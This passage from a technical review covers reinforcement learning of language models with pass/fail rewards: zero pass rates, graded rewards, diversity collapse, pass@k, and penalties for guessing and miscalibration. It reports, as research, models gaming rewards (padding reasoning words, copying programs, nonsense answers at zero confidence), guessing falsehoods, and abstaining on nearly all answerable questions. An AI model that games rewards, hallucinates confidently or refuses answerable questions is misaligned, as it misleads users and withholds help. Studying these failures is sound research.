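None of this reweighting helps if no answer passes. *RL2ML* (2026) explains that MaxRL averages over the passing answers and that its update is zero when there are none.

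### Models that never pass

OpenAI advises that reinforcement fine-tuning cannot help a model with a 0% success rate. In practice this is true of an ordinary pass/fail run, but recent experiments show several ways to overcome this limit.

A model with a measured pass rate of 0% may still pass occasionally. If its true pass rate is 2%, it has about an 8% chance of failing 128 attempts in a row, so a short evaluation can show 0% on a task that the model could learn in a long training run.

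Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) measured how much the starting success rate matters in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*. They used a binary reward to train four models to produce a particular film quotation. They then repeated the training after a supervised warm-up, in which each model learned to imitate examples, a fifth of which contained the quotation.

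| Model | Start | After training | Start, with warm-up | After training, with warm-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 3.5% | 99.9% | 28.8% | 99.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.5% | 10.0% | 14.0% | 98.7% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.0% | 92.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 42.8% | 100.0% |

The models differ in more than their starting success rates, but the warm-up comparison compares each model with itself, and all three models that had failed succeeded after a warm-up. A warm-up requires someone to supply correct examples, which is trivial for a film quotation but impossible for a problem nobody has solved.

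A model can earn partial credit without solving the whole problem. Clay and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on one problem from the 2025 AIME, which asks how many pairs of whole numbers satisfy an equation. The model's success rate started at 3.9%. A binary reward raised it to 10%, while a reward that also gave credit for five intermediate results raised it to 92%. A warm-up followed by the binary reward raised it to 86%.

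In the same experiment, the researchers also tried partial credit after training the model to avoid the correct answer, which had lowered its success rate to 0%. Its average reward rose to about 0.6, but it still never gave the right answer. It had relearned some of the steps without putting them together. The researchers also trained and tested on a single problem, with a grader built from that problem's solution, so the 92% result shows that partial credit can get a model past a bottleneck but doesn't show that it makes the model better at mathematics.

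Partial credit can also disappear when the model never succeeds. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, gave a small language model a path-finding puzzle with a hub, ten branches of ten nodes each, and a target at the end of one branch. The model never solved it, even when the researchers tried two methods that reward individual steps. These methods judge a step by whether it makes eventual success more likely, which they estimate by attempting the rest of the puzzle many times from that point. If every attempt fails, no step appears to help. Clay and colleagues' grader avoided this problem because it checked the intermediate results directly.

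Prakash and Buvanesh then used stronger models to finish the puzzle. This did produce step rewards, but the trained model still failed and often repeated characters. A method that encourages varied answers also failed. All of these methods worked on an easier puzzle that the model could already solve about 20% of the time.

Adding easier puzzles to the training data did work. When half the puzzles had five branches of five nodes, the model learned those and then the hard ones, with an ordinary binary reward and no change to the algorithm. But the easy puzzles had to require the right skill. When they had two branches of five nodes, the model learned to check two branches and then answer. When they had five branches of two nodes, it learned to look up the answer without searching. In both cases it solved the easy half of the data and none of the hard half.

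This result is compatible with a narrow reading of OpenAI's advice, since the model had some success on part of its training data. But it shows that a task with a 0% success rate can still be worth training on if the trainer can find easier versions that need the same method. Prakash and Buvanesh tested only one model on one kind of puzzle, where such versions are easy to make. For many real tasks, it is much harder to tell in advance which easy examples will transfer.

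### When graded rewards do worse

Binary rewards teach little at low pass rates, but a graded reward isn't always the better choice, as an early example from robotics showed. Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017), in *Hindsight Experience Replay*, trained a simulated robot arm to push, slide and pick up objects, with a reward that depended only on whether the object reached its target. At first the object almost never did. So the researchers also stored each failed attempt with a new target, the place where the object had ended up, which turned the failure into a success at a different goal. The arm learned the tasks this way.

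When they used rewards based on the distance to the target instead, the arm learned none of the tasks, with or without the relabelling. They suggested this was because reducing the distance is not quite the same goal as reaching the target, and because a penalty for moving the object the wrong way can teach a clumsy arm not to touch it.

Sahoo (2025), in *The Good, The Bad, and The Hybrid*, found a similar pattern in a language model trained on GSM8K. The graded reward combined how close the answer was to the right number, the probability the model assigned to its own text, how much the text resembled reasoning, and whether the reasoning agreed with the answer. Training with the binary reward, which included a small bonus for correct formatting, led to 40% accuracy, compared with 28% for the graded reward. Two schedules that moved gradually from one reward to the other both reached 33%.

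The model trained on the graded reward quickly improved the parts of the reward that were easy to improve, such as the probability of its text, without getting more answers right. Sahoo notes that a model could also earn credit by inserting words like "first" and "second" without any logic behind them. But the test had only 100 problems and each reward had only one training run, so the 12-point gap could be chance. The experiment also tested only this mixture, and a grader that checked the actual steps might have done better.

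Even an accurate graded reward can become a problem once the model is good at the task. In Clay and colleagues' quotation task, a reward based on the number of edits needed to reach the target raised one model's success rate from 0.5% to nearly 50%, compared with only 10% under the binary reward. But for a model that had already been through the supervised warm-up, the graded reward gave worse results than the binary one. A near miss earns almost full marks, so the model gains little by getting the last few characters right.

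A model can also learn to choose a safe, mediocre option when that option earns a reliable reward. In *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues (2026) trained models to make programs run faster, and the models trained with GRPO and RLOO ended up copying the input program unchanged. In an invented example, copying always earns 0.2, while a rewrite has a 10% chance of earning 1 and otherwise earns 0. The rewrite averages 0.1, so a model that maximises expected reward should copy every time. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) also finds that plain policy gradients become brittle when a safe fallback earns an intermediate reward.

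Ramasubramanian and colleagues treat a graded reward as many pass/fail rewards, one for each cutoff between 0 and 1. The expected reward is the average, over all cutoffs, of the probability that the model's reward exceeds the cutoff. Their method, TailRL, instead maximises the average of the logarithms of these probabilities, which gives more weight to reward levels the model rarely reaches. For a binary reward, all the cutoffs are equivalent and TailRL reduces to MaxRL.

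In the invented example, a model that only copies has zero chance of exceeding any cutoff above 0.2, and the logarithm of that chance is minus infinity. The best policy under TailRL tries the rewrite about 89% of the time. In the real experiment, the best of 1,024 programs from the TailRL model ran 7.7 times faster than the original. TailRL also trained a model to solve mazes from a starting success rate of 0.01%, where methods that maximise expected reward failed.

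TailRL lowers the average reward. In the example, its policy earns about 0.11 per attempt, compared with 0.2 for copying. This tradeoff is good for a user who can generate many programs, time them and keep the fastest, but bad for a user who runs the first one.

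## Which passing answers the model settles on

Most problems have more than one passing answer. A proof can take several routes, and two programs can pass the same tests with different algorithms. A binary reward gives every passing answer a 1, so something else has to determine which one a trained model produces.

Suppose a model gives three passing answers to a prompt, A with probability 0.12, B with 0.06 and C with 0.02, so its pass rate is 0.2. Without a KL penalty, a policy that always answers A has an expected reward of 1, and so does one that always answers C or any mixture of the three. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, points out that with two or more passing answers, infinitely many policies tie for the highest expected reward. A graded reward with a single top-scoring answer has only one best policy.

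### The best policy under a KL penalty

A KL penalty breaks the tie. Write π₀ for the starting model. The objective is the expected reward minus β times the divergence from π₀:

F(π) = Σ π(o)R(o) − β Σ π(o) log( π(o)/π₀(o) ).

Define a new distribution by multiplying each starting probability by exp(R/β) and dividing by the total, Z, so that the results add up to 1:

π*(o) = π₀(o) · exp(R(o)/β) / Z.

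Substituting this into the objective gives F(π) = β log Z − β KL(π‖π*). The first term does not depend on π. The second is at most zero, and equals zero only when π = π*, so π* is the only optimal policy.

With a binary reward, the probability of every passing answer is multiplied by e^(1/β) and that of every failing answer by 1, before normalization. The odds of passing therefore rise by a factor of e^(1/β). In the example, the starting odds are 0.25. With β = 0.5, the factor is 7.4 and the pass rate becomes 65%. With β = 0.1, the factor is about 22,000 and the pass rate is over 99.9%. Mroueh's formula has a larger exponent because GRPO also divides by the standard deviation.

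| | A | B | C | Failing answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.80 |
| Best policy, β = 0.5 | 0.39 | 0.19 | 0.06 | 0.35 |
| Best policy, β = 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.0002 |

A remains twice as likely as B and six times as likely as C in every row. As β falls towards zero, the best policy approaches the starting model conditioned on passing, which is the distribution produced by sampling from the starting model and discarding the failures. Dymetman calls this the filtered model and proves that it is the closest to the starting model in KL divergence of all the policies that always pass. In theory, then, a small penalty gives a model that always passes and keeps all the variety in the starting model's passing answers.

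### What gradient steps do instead

Training does not jump to the best policy. In the softmax example of the previous section, an exact gradient step without a penalty moves the logit of each passing answer in proportion to π(o)(1 − p). For two passing answers, the gap between the logits therefore grows at the rate

(π(A) − π(B)) · (1 − p).

The likelier answer gains more, which makes it likelier still at the next step. At the start, A's logit rises at a rate of 0.096, B's at 0.048 and C's at 0.016. Following the gradient in very small steps, with a single failing answer holding the other 0.80, gives these shares of the passes:

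| Pass rate | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (start) | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| 50% | 69% | 24% | 7% |
| 90% | 83% | 14% | 3% |
| 99% | 94% | 5% | 1% |

If training continues indefinitely, A's share approaches 100%, even though every passing answer earns the same reward. The quantity e^(−z), where z is an answer's logit, falls at the same rate for all passing answers. A starts with the highest logit, so its e^(−z) starts lowest and reaches zero first.

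A language model can fail in a vast number of ways, which makes the effect stronger. If very many failing answers share the 0.80 probability, each of their logits barely moves and the passing logits have to rise further. A then makes up about 98% of passing answers when the pass rate reaches 90%. Sampling also adds noise. C appears in only 15% of groups of 8 answers, compared with 64% for A, and when C is missing from a group, its probability falls relative to any passing answer that did appear.

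The example treats answers as separate, but a real model uses the same weights to produce all of them. Reinforcing one solution therefore also reinforces others that use similar words or the same method. After training, the model could still phrase its solutions in many ways but have stopped using an entire method.

### Why a small penalty protects so little

Trainers who use a KL penalty usually make it small. In the example, the divergence from the starting model is 2.12 for a policy that always answers A and 1.61 for the filtered model. With β = 0.001, the value DeepSeek used, the difference of 0.51 lowers the reward by only about 0.0005. A policy that answers A almost every time and passes 99.9% of the time therefore scores higher than one that keeps the original proportions and passes 99.8% of the time.

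This matters because, Dymetman argues, a model usually can't match the filtered model exactly. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. To produce a single passing answer reliably, it only has to learn which token comes next at each position. To match the filtered model, it has to get the proportions right at every point where passing answers branch, and for some graders no model of this kind can do so. The policies that reach the highest pass rates then tend to be ones that concentrate on a few answers, and training with a small β puts pass rate above everything else. Dymetman presents this as a qualitative prediction, not a theorem.

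In a toy example, the outputs are strings of three symbols, each 0, 1 or 2, and a string passes if its first and last symbols match. Nine of the 27 strings pass, and the starting model produces one of them about 35% of the time. The trained policy chooses each symbol based only on the previous one, so it cannot use the first symbol when choosing the last. With β = 0.2, it put 97% of its probability on 000, 111 and 222, which it can write by copying the previous symbol. With β = 0.1, it put 97% on 000 alone. The filtered model gives about 49% to the other six passing strings, which the trained policy rarely produced.

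The policy also collapsed when Dymetman let it see the whole string, even though it could then have matched the filtered model. Strong pressure to pass early in training drove the policy to a single answer before it could get near the right proportions. Starting from a solution found with a larger β greatly reduced the problem, which suggests lowering the penalty in stages.

Dymetman's main remedy is to reverse the direction of the KL divergence. The usual KL penalty averages over the model's own answers, so answers the model has stopped giving no longer count. The forward divergence, KL(filtered model ‖ π), averages over the filtered model's answers, so it becomes large if the model leaves one out. Minimising it means sampling from the starting model, keeping the answers that pass and training the model to imitate them. At a pass rate of 0.2 this takes about five samples for each one kept,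 and at a pass rate of zero it is impossible.

The remedy can greatly reduce the pass rate. In the toy model, the policy with the smallest forward divergence stays much closer to the filtered model, but it passes only 39% of the time, barely more than the starting model. A large language model is far less restricted than this toy policy, so the loss should be smaller. Dymetman cites experiments by Kruszewski and colleagues, including Dymetman, in which moving towards the forward divergence increased variety but lost some precision. Dymetman also cites Li and colleagues, who report gains in both first-try accuracy and coverage.

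### Measuring the loss with pass@k

The usual measure of coverage is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers passes. For one problem with pass rate p, it is 1 − (1 − p)^k, and a benchmark score averages this over problems. To estimate it, researchers draw n answers, count the c that pass, and compute the chance that a random k of the n include a pass. That chance is 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n.

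For a single problem, pass@k depends only on p, the probability that one sample passes. If training narrows a model from three passing answers to one, pass@k on that problem still rises as long as p does. Average pass@k across problems falls only if training lowers p on some other problem, for instance because the model abandoned the only approach that worked there. Suppose a model solves each of two problems 5% of the time. Its pass@1 is 5% and its pass@256 is almost 100%. If training raises p to 90% on the first problem and lowers it to zero on the second, average pass@1 rises to 45% while average pass@256 falls to 50%.

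Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. In one experiment they trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, with GRPO on 2,000 competition-style mathematics problems and tested it on 821 others:

| Training steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@256, training problems | Pass@1, test problems | Pass@256, test problems |
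|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The first 150 training steps raised first-try accuracy on the test problems by 15 points and lowered coverage by less than one point. The next 300 steps raised accuracy by 3 points and lowered coverage by more than 4, so much of the loss came from continuing to train after the gains had slowed. The losses are also modest compared with the remaining room for improvement, since the final model solves 28% of the test problems on the first try and the starting model could solve 69% within 256 tries.

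The other five algorithms in the comparison gave similar results. On the same test problems, their pass@256 ranged from 67.0% for DAPO to 69.7% for Reinforce++, slightly above the starting model. The gap was larger on Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, where a 32-billion-parameter starting model beat its trained version by about 9 points at k = 128.

Yue and colleagues also tried some fixes. They raised the trained model's sampling temperature, which makes its choices more random, until its outputs were as varied as the starting model's. Coverage improved a little but stayed below the starting model's. Sampling 32 answers per prompt during training instead of 8 also helped slightly. Adding a KL penalty of 0.001 left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much lower. Dymetman's argument explains why such a small penalty would give little protection, but not why it would be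 worse than no penalty. This result comes from a single comparison.

### New abilities or sharper old ones?

Yue and colleagues drew the stronger conclusion that this training, often called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), gives a model no new reasoning ability and only makes it quicker to find solutions it already had. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, their 7-billion-parameter starting model solved 23 given enough tries. The trained model solved 19, all of them among the 23. In a sample of programming problems, the trained model failed to solve four that the starting model could solve, and solved one that the starting model could not.

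They also found that the starting model assigned the trained model's answers about as much probability as its own most likely answers. But this test used only two problems and measured typical answers, while the dispute is mostly about rare ones. By contrast, a model trained to imitate a stronger model's reasoning solved more problems than its starting model at every k.

One objection is that pass@k counts lucky guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would have a 64% chance of producing the right one within 1,024 tries. Wen, Liu and colleagues therefore counted an answer as correct only if its reasoning was also correct (*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, 2025). They compared Qwen2.5-32B with the version trained with DAPO. The starting model caught up on ordinary pass@k, as Yue and colleagues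 had found, but on the stricter measure the trained model stayed ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME at every k up to 1,024.

Wen and colleagues explain why a grader that sees only the final answer can improve the reasoning. Suppose sound reasoning gets the right answer 90% of the time and flawed reasoning 30%, and the model produces each half the time. The average reward is 0.6, so sound reasoning averages 0.3 above it and flawed reasoning 0.3 below. Training therefore favours sound reasoning overall, although it still reinforces flawed reasoning whenever the answer passes. After 180 steps of their training run, the pass rate on easy questions was close to 100%, but many of the correct answers still had flawed reasoning.

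The stricter measure depends on an 8-billion-parameter language model to judge the reasoning. Wen and colleagues ran it several times per answer and checked some verdicts by hand, but a reasoning model might be more likely to accept reasoning written in a style like its own. The advantage was also mostly limited to the AIME. It was much less clear on two easier benchmarks and absent on Minerva.

Guessing can't fully explain Yue and colleagues' results either. They read the starting model's solutions to the hardest AIME problems it had solved and found sound reasoning for five of the six problems they could judge. The starting model also overtook the trained one in programming, where passing a whole test suite by luck is nearly impossible.

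A second objection is that an average can hide gains when losses are larger. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed individual problems through training. Some problems that the starting model had failed in all 256 tries became solvable, both in the training domain and on a separate benchmark, but a larger number went from solvable to unsolved. When the researchers updated the model only on the hardest group of problems, its pass@256 on difficult benchmarks rose above the starting model's. This is the most direct evidence against a fixed ceiling, though failing 256 times does not prove that the starting model could not solve a problem.

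Studies of models' internals have not settled whether this training creates new abilities or sharpens existing ones. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* identifies 13 internal features that had no measurable link to reasoning early in training and a clear one by the end, and offers them as evidence of new abilities. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) found almost no change over 13 checkpoints in how a 1-billion-parameter model represents reasoning mistakes, which they take as evidence for sharpening. But their model's first-try accuracy on GSM8K rose only from 58.0% to 61.3%, so there was little improvement to explain. Its pass@256 also rose, from 94.5% to 96.9%, which does not fit the claim that this training always narrows coverage.

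Part of the disagreement is about what counts as new. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that a model can reach new solutions by getting better at steps it already knows, because errors multiply along a chain of reasoning. A model that gets each step right 70% of the time completes a 30-step solution about once in 44,000 tries. If its accuracy rises to 95% per step, it succeeds 21% of the time, even though it has learned no new steps. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) interprets earlier experiments similarly, suggesting that models may learn to combine skills from their original training, but that it is unclear how far they can learn completely new ones.

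The evidence supports a modest version of Yue and colleagues' claim. An ordinary training run mainly makes a small or medium-sized model more likely to give solutions it could already find, and a long run can make it lose some of the rare ones. The evidence does not show that pass/fail rewards can never do more, and Yue and colleagues leave open whether training on a much larger scale would.

In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) compared ordinary training with training that included a little outside help. Across five models and three mathematics benchmarks, ordinary training lowered average pass@256 by 0.5 points. They then ran three rounds in which the model imitated a teacher's solutions to 20 problems near or beyond its limit before training with GRPO on harder material. This raised pass@256 by 9.8 points over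 the starting models. Both methods used the same binary reward, so the limit came largely from what the model could draw on when exploring. However, the teacher's solutions contained information that a pass/fail verdict does not, so the gain does not show that the reward alone can expand coverage.

### Training for more than one attempt

A trainer who wants better coverage could maximise pass@k directly, or the logarithm of the pass rate p, as MaxRL does. In the softmax example, neither would preserve B and C. Both objectives depend on the policy only through p, so their gradients point in the same direction as the gradient of p and differ only in length. The model would go through the same rows of the table above at a different speed. But both objectives give extra weight to hard prompts, which can still protect coverage. This weighting shifts training away from prompts the model already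 solves, where more training mostly concentrates the answers, and towards prompts where a rare success is about to disappear.

Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, take this approach with an objective that lies between the average reward and the highest one:

(1/b) · log E[ e^(bR) ].

As b approaches zero, this objective becomes the ordinary expected reward, and as b grows, it approaches the best reward the policy can obtain. With b = 4 and 10 answers to a hard prompt, of which only one passes, the pass gets an advantage of +1.90 and each failure gets −0.21. On an easy prompt where nine of 10 pass, each pass gets +0.03 and the one failure gets −0.24. The absolute advantages add up to almost eight times as much on the hard prompt as on the easy one, whereas under Dr. GRPO the two totals would be equal.

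Jiang and colleagues first tried the method on a choice among 100 options, with a policy that started near an option worth 0.6 when the best was worth 1. The policy stayed at 0.6 under the ordinary objective but found the best option when b was 4 or above. Because this toy problem has graded rewards, it shows that the method can escape a mediocre answer but does not test how it chooses among passing ones. Jiang and colleagues also prove that beyond some point a larger b slows progress towards the best option.

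They then trained five language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and tested them on six mathematics benchmarks, drawing 1,024 answers per problem on five of the benchmarks. They report consistently higher pass@k than GRPO, with pass@1 as good or better. Both methods used DAPO's filter to remove uniform groups, so the filter doesn't account for the difference.

Better coverage can also save computation after training. Ramasubramanian and colleagues report that in a test where models had to find the right element on a computer screen, TailRL matched RLOO's pass@1024 with 4 to 8 attempts instead of 1,024. As with the faster programs, this helps only a user who can pick out the right answer.

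## Guessing and confidence under right-or-wrong grading

A pass/fail grader counts "I don't know" as a failure. If a right answer earns 1 and everything else earns 0, a guess with probability p of being right earns p on average, while abstaining earns 0, so guessing is better whenever p is above zero. Even a random guess at a stranger's birthday earns 1/365 on average. Like an agent far below a cutoff, the model has nothing to lose by gambling.

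Training can make the model follow this incentive to guess. In the softmax example, an abstention earns the same 0 as a wrong answer, so training lowers the probabilities of both in the same proportion. A GRPO group that contains only abstentions and wrong answers produces no update. Training on a question that the model never gets right therefore cannot make it more likely to abstain, while training on any question that it sometimes gets right makes it more likely to answer. Because the model uses the same weights for all questions, this tendency to answer can spread to questions it cannot answer correctly.

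### One claim about pretraining, another about graders

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) use the guessing argument to explain why models hallucinate, or state plausible falsehoods. They asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to give a date only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. Their explanation has two parts, and either could be true without the other.

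The first part concerns pretraining, in which a model learns to imitate a large body of text. It applies even if the text contains no errors. Suppose there are |E| possible false statements and |V| valid ones. Build a test in which half the statements are valid, drawn as often as they occur in the text, and half are errors picked evenly from the |E|. Then use the model as a classifier that accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. This classifier can go wrong in two ways:

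- It accepts a fraction f of the errors. Each of them has a probability above 1/|E|, so the model produces these errors at least a fraction f of the time.
- It rejects valid statements that make up a fraction g of the text. A model that matches the text puts about g of its own probability on rejected statements. Little of that can be on valid ones, since there are few of them and each has at most 1/|E|, so the rest must be on errors.

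The classifier is wrong on (f + g)/2 of the test, and the model produces errors at a rate of about f + g or more. In full,

rate of generated errors ≥ 2 × (rate of classification errors) − |V|/|E| − δ,

where δ is the difference between the probability that the model puts on accepted statements and the probability that the text puts on them. Pretraining tends to keep δ small, because otherwise the model could lower its training loss just by scaling those probabilities up or down.

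The remaining premise is that nobody can classify some facts. Birthdays follow no pattern, so if a person's birthday is missing from the training text, a model can't tell the right date from the 364 wrong ones. Kalai and colleagues estimate how common such gaps are from the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If that share is 20% for birthdays, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of them wrong. The exact bound is lower because it subtracts several corrections. One of these is 12 percentage points for a million training examples and half a point for a billion, so the bound is informative only for large bodies of text. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) had an earlier version of this result, without prompts or abstentions.

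This doesn't make hallucination inevitable. A program that looks up answers in a database and otherwise returns "I don't know" never hallucinates, although it doesn't imitate the training text.

The second part explains why later training doesn't remove the problem. Its premises are that abstaining is never the best response under binary grading, that most influential benchmarks use binary grading, and that developers optimise their models for those benchmarks. It follows that a model that always guesses will outrank an otherwise identical model that abstains when uncertain, and that a few extra hallucination tests won't change this.

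The first premise is the guessing argument. To support the second, Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine use binary grading. The tenth, WildBench, uses a 10-point scale that may still rate "I don't know" below a flawed answer. The third premise is plausible, but they do not measure how much developers tune for leaderboards or how much hallucination this tuning causes.

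### A penalty for wrong answers

Their remedy is to charge for errors. If a wrong answer costs L points, answering earns p − (1 − p)L on average, which is positive only when p > L/(1 + L). To make the model answer only above a confidence threshold t, set L/(1 + L) = t, which gives

L = t/(1 − t).

A threshold of 0.5 requires a penalty of 1 point, 0.75 requires 3, and 0.9 requires 9. The 2025 paper lists a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 0.75, but its formula gives 3. A threshold of 0 is ordinary binary grading.

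The same rule has other forms. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) gives 1 − t for a right answer, −t for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. Another version gives 1, 0 and t for the same outcomes. All these forms differ only by a shift and a rescaling, which GRPO's normalisation cancels, so they would produce the same GRPO updates.

Kalai and colleagues propose this mainly as a change to benchmarks. They want the threshold stated in each question, because a single model can then do best at every threshold by following the stated one. If the penalty is hidden, which model does best depends on the penalty. They also want established benchmarks to adopt the rule, including SWE-bench, which tests software fixes. Other researchers have put the penalty into the training reward.

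### Training with three rewards

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, paid 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, which sets the threshold at 0.5. They used GRPO to train Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on CRAG, a set of factual questions, with a binary reward for comparison. These are averages over CRAG and three other question sets, with and without retrieved documents to consult:

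| Model and setting | Reward | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, no documents | Before training | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| | Binary | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0.0% |
| | Three-valued | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |
| Llama, documents | Before training | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| | Binary | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| | Three-valued | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |
| Qwen, no documents | Before training | 22.7% | 61.4% | 15.9% |
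| | Binary | 28.6% | 70.6% | 0.8% |
| | Three-valued | 18.6% | 12.9% | 68.5% |
| Qwen, documents | Before training | 38.6% | 46.5% | 14.9% |
| | Binary | 47.9% | 50.1% | 2.0% |
| | Three-valued | 37.6% | 14.6% | 47.8% |

The binary reward almost eliminated abstention, as the guessing argument predicts. The three-valued reward led to 61% to 82% fewer wrong answers than the binary reward, but it also lowered the share of right answers by 6 to 10 points.

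Wei and colleagues rank methods by right answers minus wrong ones. The three-valued reward uses the same scoring, so it's no surprise that training on it ranked first. Better evidence comes from a set of hard CRAG questions that almost no method could answer. The binary model got nearly all of these wrong, while the three-valued model abstained on 84.5% of them, so it had evidently learned something about which questions it couldn't answer.

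They also varied the reward for abstaining. If it is a, answering is better when p − (1 − p) > a, or p > (1 + a)/2. The last two columns score the Llama results on CRAG, with documents, at two different penalties:

| Reward for abstaining | Implied threshold | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score, errors cost 1 | Score, errors cost 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% | 30.8 | −23.0 |
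| 0 | 0.50 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 37.2 | −1.6 |
| +0.5 | 0.75 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% | 34.7 | 3.1 |

Behaviour moved in the predicted direction. Wei and colleagues' conclusion that a reward of 0 is best holds only if the penalty for an error is 1 point. If the penalty is 3 points, a reward of +0.5 is best and is the only one of the three rewards that beats always abstaining.

The penalty is therefore a cutoff that someone has to choose, and one that suits a pub quiz would not suit a question about a drug dose. Kalai and colleagues concede that an ideal penalty would reflect the harm an error does in each application. They consider that impractical and accept somewhat arbitrary thresholds as long as the instructions state them. They also acknowledge that grading responses only as right, wrong or "I don't know" leaves out hedged answers, requests for clarification and the size of a mistake.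 *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) notes that a fixed penalty gives only one trade-off between accuracy and coverage. Reinforced Hesitation, an earlier method, trains a separate model for each penalty.

### When models refuse too much

An "I don't know" that is never penalized is a safe fallback, much like copying the input program in the speed-up task, and a model can settle on it too early. Suppose that on one question a model abstains half the time, answers correctly 5% of the time and answers wrongly 45% of the time. With rewards of 0 for abstaining, 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, the average reward is −0.4. In the softmax example, the logit for abstaining then rises at a rate of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20, and the logit for the right answer at only 0.05 × 1.4 = 0.07. The model comes to favor abstaining, although always giving the right answer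 would earn the most. As it abstains more, it samples the right answer less often and has fewer chances to learn it. Under a binary reward, the logit for the right answer would have risen and the logit for abstaining would have fallen.

This is a drawback when the model could have learned to solve the problem, as in much of mathematics. It matters less for obscure facts, where learning one answer doesn't help the model answer the next question.

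In the worst case, a model abstains on everything. Researchers have reported this collapse in reinforcement learning, and *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) trains search agents with a reward designed to prevent it. The agent earns more for refusing a question when its estimated chance of success is low, and the reward for refusing changes when the refusal rate across a batch drifts from its expected level.

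Imitation training, like penalties, can make a model refuse too often. Wei and colleagues also tested R-Tuning, which trains a model to imitate "I don't know" answers on questions it failed in all 256 attempts. The model then abstained on 91.3% of GSM8K questions and got 2.4% right, down from 83.0% before training. The model trained with the three-valued reward abstained on 2.7% and got 84.6% right.

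### Paying for an honest confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, avoid choosing a threshold for training. Their model gives an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1. Writing v for the grader's verdict, 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, the reward is

R = v − (q − v)².

A right answer earns 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one earns −q². If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is

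p[1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p)q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)².

The last term is zero only when q = p, so the model does best by stating the true probability that its answer is right. The expected reward is then p², which rises with p, so the model should still give its most likely answer. An answer with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.36 on average if the model states 0.6, but only 0.20 if it claims certainty. A different answer with a 30% chance can earn at most 0.09 on average.

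Both terms are necessary. With the squared error alone, a model can get a perfect score by writing nonsense and stating zero confidence. When Damani and colleagues trained a model this way, its accuracy fell to zero.

The choice of scoring rule also matters. The logarithmic score also rewards honest probabilities, but its penalties have no upper limit. Adding it to the correctness reward gives an honest model p + p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p) on average. This is negative for any p between 0 and about 0.65, so a model in that range earns more by giving a deliberately nonsensical answer with zero confidence. In a toy task of predicting random draws, the model learned to do this. On a realistic question set it did not, and it was only slightly less accurate than the squared-error version.

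One version of the error penalties gives a reward of 1 − t for a correct answer, −t for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. If the model answers whenever its stated confidence q exceeds t, its reward averaged evenly over all thresholds from 0 to 1 is vq − q²/2, where v is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. This is half the squared-error reward R, so training on stated confidence is equivalent to training on every threshold at once, and a user can choose a threshold afterwards.

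Damani and colleagues trained a model on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several paragraphs, and removed some of those paragraphs so that the model would often be unsure. They ran a second experiment on mathematics. To measure calibration error, they sorted answers into ten bins by stated confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins. "Other" is the average over five or six datasets unlike the training data.

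| Model and training data | Tested on | Accuracy: binary | Accuracy: with confidence | Calibration error: binary | Calibration error: with confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | HotpotQA | 63.0% | 62.1% | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| | Other | 53.9% | 56.2% | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | Mathematics | 72.9% | 72.7% | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| | Other | 52.5% | 50.9% | 0.49 | 0.25 |
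| OLMo-2-7B, HotpotQA | HotpotQA | 61.7% | 61.3% | 0.38 | 0.09 |
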